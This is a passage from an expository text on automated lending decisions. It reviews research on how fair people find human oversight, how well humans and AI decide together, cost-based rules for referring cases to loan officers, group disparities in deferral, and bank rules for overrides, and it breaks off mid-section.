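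That dislike is harder to interpret because the vignette for the algorithm alone stated that no human could override it. Participants may have objected to the lack of any way to correct a mistake rather than to the absence of a person as such.

A factorial survey can separate the two. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose online loan application a bank had refused. The story's 24 versions differed in four ways: whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee oversaw the algorithm, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The employee stepped in only when the algorithm's confidence was low, similar to the example lender's review band.

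This oversight made no detectable difference to ratings of procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. A right to contest the refusal did raise procedural fairness, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.14, meaning it accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside. Explanations had an effect of 0.22 on informational fairness. Procedural fairness predicted how fair people thought the process was overall better than informational fairness did.

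In one version, Kim could object to the refusal and add information, and the same system would look at the case again. In another, a new human reviewer would decide afresh on the old information. Both options raised procedural fairness, with no significant difference between them. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that Kim had a voice rose from −1.84 without a right to contest, but stayed negative at −0.81 and −0.65 with one.

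For the example lender, this suggests that an appeal route would increase acceptance more than an announcement that officers review borderline scores. But in their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had an employee overseeing the algorithm. They may have wanted a person to talk to, which a behind-the-scenes check does not offer.

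A later experiment did find that people consider a procedure fairer when a person is involved. In 2025, Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a fictional city that uses AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI judged each reported property and its output triggered a warning letter. In the other, the AI only flagged properties, and a civil servant assessed each flag and decided whether to send the letter. People rated the second procedure 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, a much larger gap than any in the table above.

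The researchers also asked about three qualities of the decision-maker: ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person) and integrity (holding to acceptable principles). The version with the civil servant scored higher on all three, with effect sizes (eta squared) of 0.32, 0.18 and 0.24. Perceived ability and integrity predicted fairness ratings. Benevolence did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other two, and its average stayed below the midpoint even with the civil servant in charge. The civil servant was the same in every version, so the experiment does not show whether loan applicants would prefer a senior officer, a specially trained one or one from their own community.

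The loan and rental experiments probably disagree because the human had a different job in each. The bank employee checked a minority of the machine's decisions, while the civil servant made every decision with the machine's help. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits the table, where a person who always makes their own analysis does better than one who sometimes does. However, it relies on comparing different experiments, and a warning letter about an illegal rental is not much like a refused loan.

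### The task, the stakes and the human alternative

Early researchers explained people's reactions by the type of task. In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee found that people considered algorithmic and human decisions equally fair when the task was mechanical. When the task seemed to need human judgement, they considered the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. Grange (2022), in *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability*, summarises Lee's findings this way but notes that the wider evidence has no clear pattern. Rosanna Nagtegaal found a similar result in a 2021 study of public employees, who thought a person fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and an algorithm fairer for simple ones.

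Newer work supports this only in part. Moritz and colleagues also considered the type of task, but report that reactions depend on two other conditions. Studies of the same task can produce opposite results. In a 2020 survey by Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues, students thought an algorithm was fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee, whereas the American participants in the school-admission vignette preferred the human board.

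Higher stakes do not necessarily make people favor human involvement. Theo Araujo and colleagues reported in 2020 that people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. In the loan experiment, people clearly saw a home loan as more important than a holiday loan, but this did not change how oversight or a right to contest affected their ratings.

*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, by Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), is the most recent comparison across several decisions. They assigned each of 777 people in the United States to one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable it would be for an employee, and for an automated system, to make the assessment. The last column gives the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when people favour neither overall and 1 when everyone with a preference favours the human.

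| Decision | Found a human acceptable | Found automation acceptable | Lean towards the human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interest rate on a mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 0.59 |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 0.57 |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 0.17 |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% | Not significant |

In three of the four scenarios, participants significantly preferred a human decision to an automated one. Support for human decisions varied by 30 percentage points between the least and most acceptable scenarios, while support for automation varied by only 15. The preference for humans was weak in prison sentencing and absent in insurance, the two scenarios in which fewer than half of the participants found a human decision acceptable.

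Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's table shows the same pattern. The algorithm's rating is nearly the same for school admission and policing, while the human rating falls from 5.15 for school admission to 4.51 for policing. The researchers suggest that police abuses have reduced trust in human officers. They also cite an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the local police were Black. Much of people's apparent attitude to algorithms thus reflects how they view the people who would otherwise decide. If a lender's loan officers have a poor reputation in group B, human review is unlikely to reassure applicants from that group.

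The large gaps for mortgages and hiring may be partly due to the method. Bosri and colleagues had each participant rate both options, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach showed each participant only one, which is also what real applicants usually see. Side-by-side comparison can reveal a preference that doesn't appear in separate ratings. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal's study found that for complex tasks, a preference involving a mix of human and algorithm appeared only when participants saw the options together.

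None of these experiments used a language model to make or explain the decision. Participants read about "a computer algorithm" or an AI system, so it is still unknown whether people would feel more heard by a system that can converse with them. Bosri and colleagues collected responses between April and August 2025, when chatbots were already widely used, and participants still preferred humans.

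### Why people object

One explanation is that people worry a decision-maker will overlook what is special about their case, which psychologists call "uniqueness neglect". Grange tested this with 300 North American students and recent graduates, who imagined applying to a graduate programme. Either a person or a computer system assessed the applications, by applying published criteria or by predicting success from past experience or data. On a seven-point scale, the worry averaged 5.20 with the computer and 4.70 with the person. For each extra point of worry, people's attitude to the process was 0.37 points less favourable.

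By that estimate, the extra half point of worry would lower attitudes by only about 0.2 points. Perceived procedural justice mattered more, with each additional point raising attitudes by an estimated 0.71 points, but it did not differ significantly between the person and the computer. Whether the criteria were fixed in advance or emerged from past cases also made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that people do not care how the criteria are set, because many readers missed the distinction. Even those whose vignette described a computer learning from past admissions tended to agree that it relied only on published criteria.

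In the comments about mortgages that Bosri and colleagues collected, people worried about immigrants, young adults and gig workers who lack a long credit history, and about borrowers who had recovered from past financial trouble. These worries are about accuracy as much as dignity. Applicants with a short credit history want the lender to notice that it is short, and a better model might do that just as well as a loan officer could.

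Another explanation is that people want someone accountable who can hear an objection and correct a mistake. The effect of a right to contest in the loan experiment supports this, as do the interviews that Yurrita and colleagues held with 21 people who rent out holiday homes. Eight of them expected civil servants to correct the AI's errors, and one wanted owners to have "a chance to at least defend and argue", while admitting that owners might lie. If this explanation is right, people may accept a good deal of automation as long as they can reach someone with the power to change the result. But in the loan experiment, adding information and going back to the same system raised fairness ratings about as much as a second look by a person, so the second look need not come from a person.

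One explanation is that people simply dislike losing. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested this in 39 courses at a German university rather than with vignettes. Students ranked the topics they wanted to work on and then received one. Students in some courses were told that the lecturer would allocate the topics, and those in others that an AI would do it and the lecturer would have no say. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Lecturers who were supposedly deciding took a break of two or three minutes to make the story believable.

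Among the 329 students in the analysis, the label made no difference. The data fitted the hypothesis of no effect on fairness about five times better than the alternative. Telling students that the process was fair did not help either. Students who considered their topic favourable gave higher ratings for fairness, trust and satisfaction. They rated favourability after the allocation, in the same survey, so part of the link may run the other way, with a good impression of the process making the topic seem better. The stakes were also low compared with those of a mortgage decision.

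A human can also refuse people, however, so disliking a bad result does not explain why they would prefer a human to an algorithm. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. When the decision went against them, participants thought an AI fairer than a human, because it seemed unemotional, and reacted less negatively to its decisions. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants still had preferences between procedures when they did not know who had won or lost.

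The outcome of a decision strongly affects how satisfied people are, but it doesn't explain why they prefer human involvement. The evidence is firmest for answerability, because the loan experiment directly varied the right to contest a decision and found a clear effect. People also worry about being treated as a number, though Grange's figures suggest that this has a modest effect on attitudes. A lender's appeal desk serves people who want someone answerable, while people who fear being treated as a number may want a conversation before the decision.

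### Would people accept a fairness filter?

Most of this research concerns who decides, and much less concerns checks on how outcomes differ between groups. Bosri and colleagues asked people to choose between accuracy and equal treatment, using hair colour as a stand-in for bias between groups. The four options ranged from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but gives highly incorrect results. In the mortgage scenario, 75% chose one of the two options that put accuracy first, and in the hiring scenario 68% did.

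This result does not show that three-quarters of a lender's applicants would oppose a fairness filter, because hair colour has no history of exclusion from credit comparable to that of race. The unbiased option was also a very bad system, whereas a real filter may reduce accuracy only slightly. Participants still valued fairness. When the alternative was a greater risk that someone could find out whose sensitive data had trained the system, 76% put fairness first in the hiring scenario, but 60% put privacy first in the mortgage scenario.

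### From acceptance to legitimacy

Suppose the lender surveys its applicants and most of them call its procedure fair. Social scientists often use "legitimate" for whatever people regard as rightful, and in that sense the procedure is legitimate almost by definition. But "legitimate" can also mean that the lender is justified in using the procedure, and a survey alone cannot establish that.

The first difficulty is that a survey partly measures how many people got what they wanted. For example, if 90% of approved loan applicants and 30% of refused ones call the procedure fair, an algorithm that approves the 5,900 of 10,000 applicants who score 210 or more will be called fair by 65% of all applicants. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 190, 7,200 applicants get a loan and the figure rises to 73%, although the procedure is just as accurate, explainable and correctable as before.

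The overall figure also obscures lower acceptance in the smaller group. With the cut-off at 210, 67.5% of group A would call the procedure fair but only 57% of group B would, because the algorithm refuses a larger share of them. The results also depend on who is surveyed. Grange acknowledges that her sample consisted entirely of people who had got into university, so it excluded those with most reason to object to an admissions process.

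A more serious objection is that an organisation can raise acceptance by adding a token reviewer who improves no decisions, like the hypothetical loan officer who has under a minute per file and never changes a result. Participants in the experiments responded to a sentence mentioning a human, and nobody checked whether the human improved the decisions. The students in Germany could not tell that a lecturer who claimed to be allocating topics was only taking a break.

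In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, participants rated the procedure 0.56 points fairer than an algorithm alone when a person always made their own analysis, but only 0.20 points fairer when the person usually just relied on the algorithm. Participants knew how little this passive reviewer did, so an organisation that is honest about using such a reviewer might get roughly a third of the possible gain. To get the rest without a real review, it would have to mislead people about what the reviewer does. The loan experiment points the same way, since occasional oversight brought no gain there when it was disclosed.

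Defenders of the survey can reply that perceived fairness matters in itself. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that a democratic government has to respond in some way to the procedures its citizens prefer, and that people who see a procedure as fair are more likely to comply with the result. Full automation also places a psychological burden on the people subject to it, which should count even if the algorithm makes no more mistakes than a person. On this view, people's wish to have a human look at their case is a reason to provide one, even if the review does not improve the decision.

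The reply succeeds for preferences about how people are treated. Someone who wants a hearing before losing their home or job has a claim to one whatever the error rate. But the reply does not justify a token reviewer, because an officer who never opens the file does not give anyone a hearing. And insofar as people value human review because they expect it to be more accurate, their acceptance rests on a belief that may be false. Whether review improves accuracy depends on which cases the reviewer sees and what they know about them.

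Acceptance is therefore better evidence of legitimacy when people know what they are accepting. The example lender could test this with a small change to its survey, telling half of the applicants only that an officer reviews borderline cases, and the other half how long the officer spends on a file and how often the result changes. If approval is much lower in the second group, the first group was approving of a different procedure from the one the lender uses.

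## Deciding which cases go to a person

An organisation that may lawfully automate a decision still has to divide the work between the algorithm and people. The algorithm can decide every case alone, it can decide most cases and refer the rest to a person, or a person can decide every case with the score as advice. For the example lender, having an officer review all 10,000 applications would cost 3,000,000 a month, while reviewing only those that score from 190 to 209 would cost 390,000. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (Okeke and Abel, 2026), a review of 62 works on company strategy, adds a fourth arrangement that lenders seldom consider. The organisation combines human and AI judgements instead of passing the case from one to the other.

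Which arrangement is best depends on what a person adds to the score.

### What a person is supposed to add

Two researchers at Kozminski University in Warsaw disagreed about this in a 2026 exchange. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it predicts more accurately. His idea of rationality includes not just hitting a target but also noticing that a case does not fit the usual categories and asking whether the target is worth pursuing.

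He describes four ways in which AI weakens this capacity. First, an algorithm is built to optimize a measurable stand-in for the real goal. One US health-care algorithm used past spending to measure medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Second, staff defer to the score, which is called automation bias. Third, data leaves out context, so a benefits system that requires a fixed address fails a homeless claimant. Fourth, precise answers discourage people from questioning the target. When something goes wrong, people blame an official who had the formal power to disagree but lacked the time or information to do so.

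Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak compares real algorithms with idealised people. She argues that organisations run entirely by people also stop questioning their assumptions, and cites research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where institutional routines kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. She also objects to generalising from failures, and sees the health-care case as an argument for choosing a better measure of need. She adds that formal systems have an advantage, because outsiders can inspect a written rule more easily than an official's hunch.

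Przegalinska is right that a lender has to compare its algorithm with the loan officers it actually employs, as they work on busy days. But better design does not fully answer Jemielniak's point about context, since no application form has a field for everything that could matter. Of his four mechanisms, missing context is the only one that gives a reason to send an individual case to a person. A badly chosen target, for example, distorts every case in the same way, so an officer who reads one file at a time will have trouble noticing it.

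Neither of them measures how often people improve on an algorithm's decisions. Experiments do.

### Do people and algorithms decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

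People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks with a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a loan, this shortfall was 0.27.

The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy:

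| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new papers, reads them and updates the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers,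 and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and reach the same conclusion, so that conclusion is unlikely to be peculiar to one set of experiments.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think this conclusion is too pessimistic. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, the human–AI combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (−0.17). With it, the combination tended to do slightly better (0.12), and better still if the AI also gave explanations (0.30). All three estimates are compatible with no difference, and no experiment had varied the feedback itself. A lender would also struggle to provide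 such feedback, because a loan officer learns about a default months or years later and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Results are more encouraging when people give their own answer without first seeing the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. However, someone must still examine every case.

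None of this evidence directly tests referral. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their gain of 0.22 over the better performer could easily be chance. The 2026 analysis also links dividing the work to better joint results, but because it compares different studies, it cannot show that the division caused them.

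The closest evidence comes from two experiments by economists. In one of them, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, extra context about the patient, or both. On average, the context improved the radiologists' performance but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both partly reflected the same facts. The researchers conclude that a case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

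*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that the best policy lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases to send to people, and showing them the prediction added a negligible amount.

If the example lender's scores are more accurate than its officers on ordinary files, having officers who can see the scores decide all 10,000 applications would probably make the decisions worse, as well as costing more. Officers are more useful on files where they can find out something the score does not reflect, so the lender needs a rule for choosing those files.

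### When a review pays for itself

Call an applicant's chance of default *p*. If the lender approves the loan, its average loss from a wrong decision is 5,000 × *p*. If it refuses, it loses 1,000 whenever the applicant would have repaid, which is 1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two losses are equal when

5,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000) = 16.7%.

Approving is cheaper than refusing only when the chance of default is below 16.7%. The lender's cut-off of 210 corresponds to exactly that chance, so it is in the right place for these costs.

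Even the choice with the lower expected loss is sometimes wrong. When an applicant has a 5% chance of default, the lender approves the loan and expects to lose 250. At 20% it refuses and expects to lose 800, because four in five such applicants would have repaid. The expected loss is highest at the cut-off between approving and refusing, where it reaches 833, and falls on either side.

A reviewer can prevent part of this loss by finding good applicants among the refusals or bad ones among the approvals. A review is worth its price when it prevents a loss of more than 300.

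Suppose reviewers remove half the expected loss. Then a case is worth referring if its expected loss is above 600. Approving an applicant has an expected loss of 5,000*p*, which is above 600 when *p* is more than 12%. Refusing an applicant has an expected loss of 1,000(1 − *p*), which is above 600 when *p* is less than 40%. So the lender should refer applicants whose chance of default is between 12% and 40%.

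If reviewers remove only a third of the loss, they save at most 278 per case (a third of 833). A review costs 300, so no case is worth referring. Reviewers must remove at least 36% of the loss (300 / 833) to justify a review even at the cut-off, where there is most to save.

| Share of the loss that reviewers remove | Chance of default at which to refer |
|---|---|
| All of it | 6% to 70% |
| Half | 12% to 40% |
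| 40% | 15% to 25% |
| 36% | 16.7% only |
| A third | Never |

The ranges are lopsided because the expected loss rises by 50 for each percentage point in the chance of default up to the cut-off, then falls by only 10 for each point beyond it. A review band that extends equally far on either side of the cut-off is therefore wrong for this lender. Its existing band, which covers scores from 190 to 209, corresponds to default chances from 16.7% to 25%. That band is nearly right if reviewers remove 40% of the loss, although it leaves out applicants who score just above the cut-off, where an officer might stop a bad loan. It is much too narrow if reviewers remove half.

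Removing 40% is harder than it sounds. Of the 1,300 applicants in the band, 260 would default and 1,040 would repay, so refusing them all costs the lender 1,040,000. Each good applicant an officer approves saves 1,000, and each bad one loses 5,000. If officers approved 540 applicants who would repay and 30 who would default, they would save 390,000, just enough to cover the cost of the reviews. About 5% of the loans they approved would default, compared with 20% across the band. An officer who approved applicants at random would lose an average of 200 per approval, before the cost of the review.

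The results also change if the lender counts applicants' losses as well as its own. If it added another 1,000 for the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses, the break-even chance of default would rise to 2,000 / 7,000 = 28.6%, and the algorithm would recommend approving everyone in the present band. Reviewers who remove only a third of the loss, who were never worth hiring before, would then pay for themselves when the chance of default is between 18% and 55%. The calculation does not include the value to applicants of being heard, and the law may require a person to take part even where a review costs more than it saves.

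### Chow's rule

The lender's calculation is a version of a rule that *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970. In its simplest form, a wrong decision costs 1, a correct decision costs nothing, and a referral costs *c*. The algorithm should refer a case when the probability of the outcome lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, where the algorithm decides alone if the probability is below 20% or above 80%. If a referral costs more than 0.5, the algorithm never refers, because choosing the more likely outcome is wrong at most half the time.

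The referral cost has to include losses from the mistakes the reviewer still makes. It can also vary by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For an applicant with a 20% chance of default and a reviewer who halves the loss, the lender pays 300 for the review and still expects to lose 400. It should refer the applicant, because the total of 700 is less than the 800 it would lose by refusing automatically.

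When the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the range is centred on 50%. The example lender's mistakes have very different costs, so using entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, to choose files for review would send its officers the wrong ones. Entropy is 0 when an outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the chances are even. It makes sense for systems that simply predict the more likely outcome, which Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) use it to analyse in *Unequal Uncertainty*. If the lender referred every applicant with entropy above 0.9, its officers would get people with a default chance between about 32% and 68%, and nobody near the cut-off. There is little doubt that the lender should refuse an applicant with a 50% chance of default, even though it is very uncertain whether that person will default. Halving the expected loss there saves 250, which is less than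 a review costs.

### What a miscalibrated score does to referral

Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. An approximately calibrated score can be enough for a lender, so that about 20% of the applicants given a 20% chance of default do default. A single cut-off requires the score to be right at only one probability, while a referral rule requires it to be right at at least two, one at each end of the range it sends to a person. The upper end lies among applicants the lender usually refuses, who leave no repayment record. To check the score there, the lender has to extrapolate from applicants it approved or approve a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse.

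A score can also be calibrated for all applicants together but wrong for a particular group. Sargeant and colleagues call calibration within each group *within-group calibration* and note that developers rarely check even overall calibration. For example, a certain score might mean a 45% chance of default across all applicants but only 30% in group B, because short credit histories pull down that group's scores. If reviewers remove half the loss, the lender would refuse everyone at 45% without a review. At group B's true figure of 30%, a review would save 350 and be worth paying for, but the people in that group whom the model misjudges most would not get one.

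### Learning to defer

We have assumed so far that a reviewer removes the same share of the loss in every case, but real officers are better at some files than others. Suppose two applicants each have a 20% chance of default and an expected loss of 800. The first has a short credit history, and a phone call to the employer would settle most of the doubt. The second has an erratic income that no officer can predict. If a reviewer removes 60% of the loss in the first file and 20% in the second, the reviews save 480 and 160. A rule based on the average of 40% refers both applicants and gains 40 after paying for two reviews. Referring only the first applicant gains 180 after paying for one.

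*Learning to defer*, a method introduced in 2018, uses data to find such differences. The developer trains the system on past cases that record both what happened and what the human expert decided, so it can estimate where the expert is likely to be right and the algorithm wrong. In some versions, the system learns the prediction and the referral rule together, which lets the algorithm concentrate on the cases that people handle badly. In others, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) calls post-hoc approaches, the algorithm stays fixed and the system learns only when to refer a case to a person. A bank whose scoring model has already been approved would find the post-hoc version easier to adopt.

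The idea fits the evidence on human-AI combinations well, since it looks for the cases that people judge better, but its weakness is the data it needs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists its method's assumptions, including that expert decisions are recorded and that experts do not change their behaviour. A lender has officers' decisions mainly for files that an earlier rule sent to them, and repayment records mainly for approved applicants. Officers also leave, get new instructions and react to the algorithm. The paper also warns that error rates may differ between subgroups, and that accountability may be unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

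Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that managers can pick the wrong algorithm for their own goals if they ignore how officials will change its recommendations, even when officials are allowed to change only a small fraction of cases. They suggest choosing the algorithm that performs best under the worst changes the officials could make.

### When reviewers run short of time

A lender may find more cases worth reviewing than its officers can handle. One remedy is a rule that limits referrals, as distinct from overrides. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes Pietraszek's model, which minimises total cost while keeping the share of referred cases below a set value. This has the same effect as raising the price of a review. If officers who remove half the loss have time only for cases where a review saves at least 375, the referral range shrinks from 12–40%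 to 15–25%.

Whether to refer a case can also depend on how busy the reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model either answers a question itself or refers it to experts with limited capacity. The system learns when to refer as it runs, from feedback that arrives late and only on referred cases. When the experts are busy, a further referral is harder to justify because it adds to the queue. This makes sense for routine questions, but with loans, an applicant at 195 might get an officer on a quiet Tuesday and an automatic refusal on a busy Friday, which would be hard to defend to the applicant. Letting the file wait until Monday would avoid this but delay the decision.

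Reviewers also make more mistakes when they are tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks how much work a person has already done, accounts for changes in their performance, and keeps their share of the cases between an upper and a lower limit. In the lending example, if officers removed half the loss in the morning but only a third in the late afternoon, paying them to review cases would be worthwhile only in the morning.

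### Who ends up with a reviewer

Referral rules can treat groups differently without mentioning those groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model has fewer examples of a small subgroup to learn from, so it is less confident in its predictions about that subgroup's members. A rule that sends cases below a confidence threshold to a person will therefore refer members of the smallest subgroups most often, and these subgroups tend to be minorities.

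Whether this harms them depends on what the referral replaces. In the lending example, 12.5% of group A and 15% of group B fall in the review band, so group B gets slightly more human review. But among people below the cut-off, whom the algorithm would otherwise refuse, an officer reviews 33% of those in group A and 27% of those in group B. This is because a larger share of group B's low scorers are below 190, where refusal is automatic. A lender could truthfully report that it reviews a larger share of group B's applications, even though group B's low scorers are less likely to be reviewed.

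Another danger is that the model is confident and wrong about a group, so that group's cases never reach a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this in five datasets of images and text. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves other cases to someone else. Raising the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate on average in all five datasets, but mainly for groups on which the model was already accurate.

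In one dataset, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it could abstain on half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more often.

For example, a model that reads chest X-rays can learn to detect fluid around the lung by looking for the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. It may then confidently classify an untreated patient, who has fluid but no tube, as healthy. Similarly, a lending model might learn that people who move frequently tend to default, and confidently refuse applicants whose jobs require them to move.

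These accuracy figures cover only the cases that the model still decides. A good reviewer could narrow the final gap between groups by deciding the remaining cases especially well, but cannot help people whose cases the model keeps. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. This requires knowing each person's group during training, which a lender may not know. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust an existing score to keep both group differences and abstentions within set limits. In their tests, a moderate rate of abstention removed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although a person still has to decide the cases the algorithm leaves.

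Referring some groups to a person more often than others may also be unlawful. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain scores from loan officers could fail this test, because it pushes under-represented applicants into a slower process that varies more from officer to officer. They prefer to show the officer every score and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. The flag keeps everyone in the same process, but they do not claim that it improves decisions, and an officer may read it as a reason to refuse.

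Their legal argument compares two systems in which a person always decides. The example lender refers applicants to a person when it would otherwise refuse them automatically, so they may well benefit from a slower human decision. Applicants just above the cut-off are more likely to complain, because without the review they would have been approved instantly.

### What confidence means in a language model

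A conventional credit model estimates the chance of an event, such as repayment, and the lender can later check whether it happened. Language models answer in words, and it is less clear what their confidence refers to. If a lender asks one whether to approve an application, 90% confidence might mean a 90% chance of repayment, a 90% chance that the answer follows the lender's policy, or nothing that anyone can check.

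Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested confidence-based referral with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,586 questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. They asked the model each question 20 times and measured its confidence in two ways. First, they had it output a confidence number with each answer and averaged the numbers for the most common answer. Second, they grouped differently worded answers that meant the same thing and measured how far the answers agreed.

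They then calibrated the numbers using questions with known answers, by fitting a curve that converts each level of confidence into the share of answers that were right. After calibration, stated confidence worked better than agreement. Agreement measures only whether a model is consistent, and a model that misreads a missing card limit as a maxed-out card may do so 20 times out of 20.

Referral still gained almost nothing. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the best mix of model and human answers was right on 69.3%. One reason was that people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect referral would have reached only about 78%. The other was that the model's confidence looked much the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to which questions to refer.

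The questions on which the model was least confident were mostly hard for people too. People working alone answered 28.4% of them correctly, and the model answered 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at catching its mistakes.

The experiment's participants were recruited online, many of the questions needed expert knowledge, and stronger models are now available. Referral could work much better at a bank, where a loan officer can phone an employer and get information that no participant had. But the experiment shows that a lender cannot assume a language model's confidence will identify the files where an officer would help. The lender needs to compare the model and its officers on its own past cases.

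It can also refer files because of facts anyone can check, such as a missing credit limit or an income figure that conflicts with a payslip. Such a rule would have sent the file of the applicant who scored 200 to an officer, along with the reason for the referral. A confidence measure might well have missed the problem, because nothing in the model's data showed that the highest past balance was not the real limit.

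## Who may override, on what grounds and how often

The lender needs rules on what an officer may do with the file of the applicant who scored 200. Banks had to write such rules early. In 1997, when credit scores were already more than 50 years old, the OCC issued a bulletin on them. In an appendix, the regulator classified overrides by their grounds, defined two override rates and asked banks to set a limit.

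### Three grounds for an override

*Policy overrides* follow special rules that managers set for certain kinds of application. For instance, a lender might approve any existing mortgage customer who scores at least 180. *Informational overrides* are based on facts missing from the score, such as large deposits at the bank or good collateral. *Intuitive overrides* are based on "gut feeling".

If a refused applicant asks why someone with the same score got a loan, the lender can defend a policy override by showing the rule, and an informational override by showing the fact behind it. An override based on a gut feeling gives others nothing to check. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, warns that such a feeling may come from a racial or other stereotype. Examiners should ask whether a specific fact about creditworthiness prompted the feeling; if the officer can name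 one, the override was informational.

Some grounds for an override have little to do with repayment. A bank may approve a weak application because the applicant is a celebrity or is related to an important customer. The handbook calls this an accommodation loan. Such a loan may not be illegal discrimination, but the bank would have trouble justifying it to a refused applicant with the same score.

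*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a paper on rules and discretion in court, gives errors in the data and unusual facts about the case as two reasons for letting a person override an algorithm. These call for different remedies. The applicant at 200 has a data error, the missing card limit. If the officer approves the loan without fixing it, the wrong figure stays on file, and the lender's records show a disagreement with the model when the problem was bad data. Correcting the figure and rescoring the file is better. An override suits unusual facts the model doesn't use, such as savings.

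### Counting overrides

The OCC recommended two formulas:

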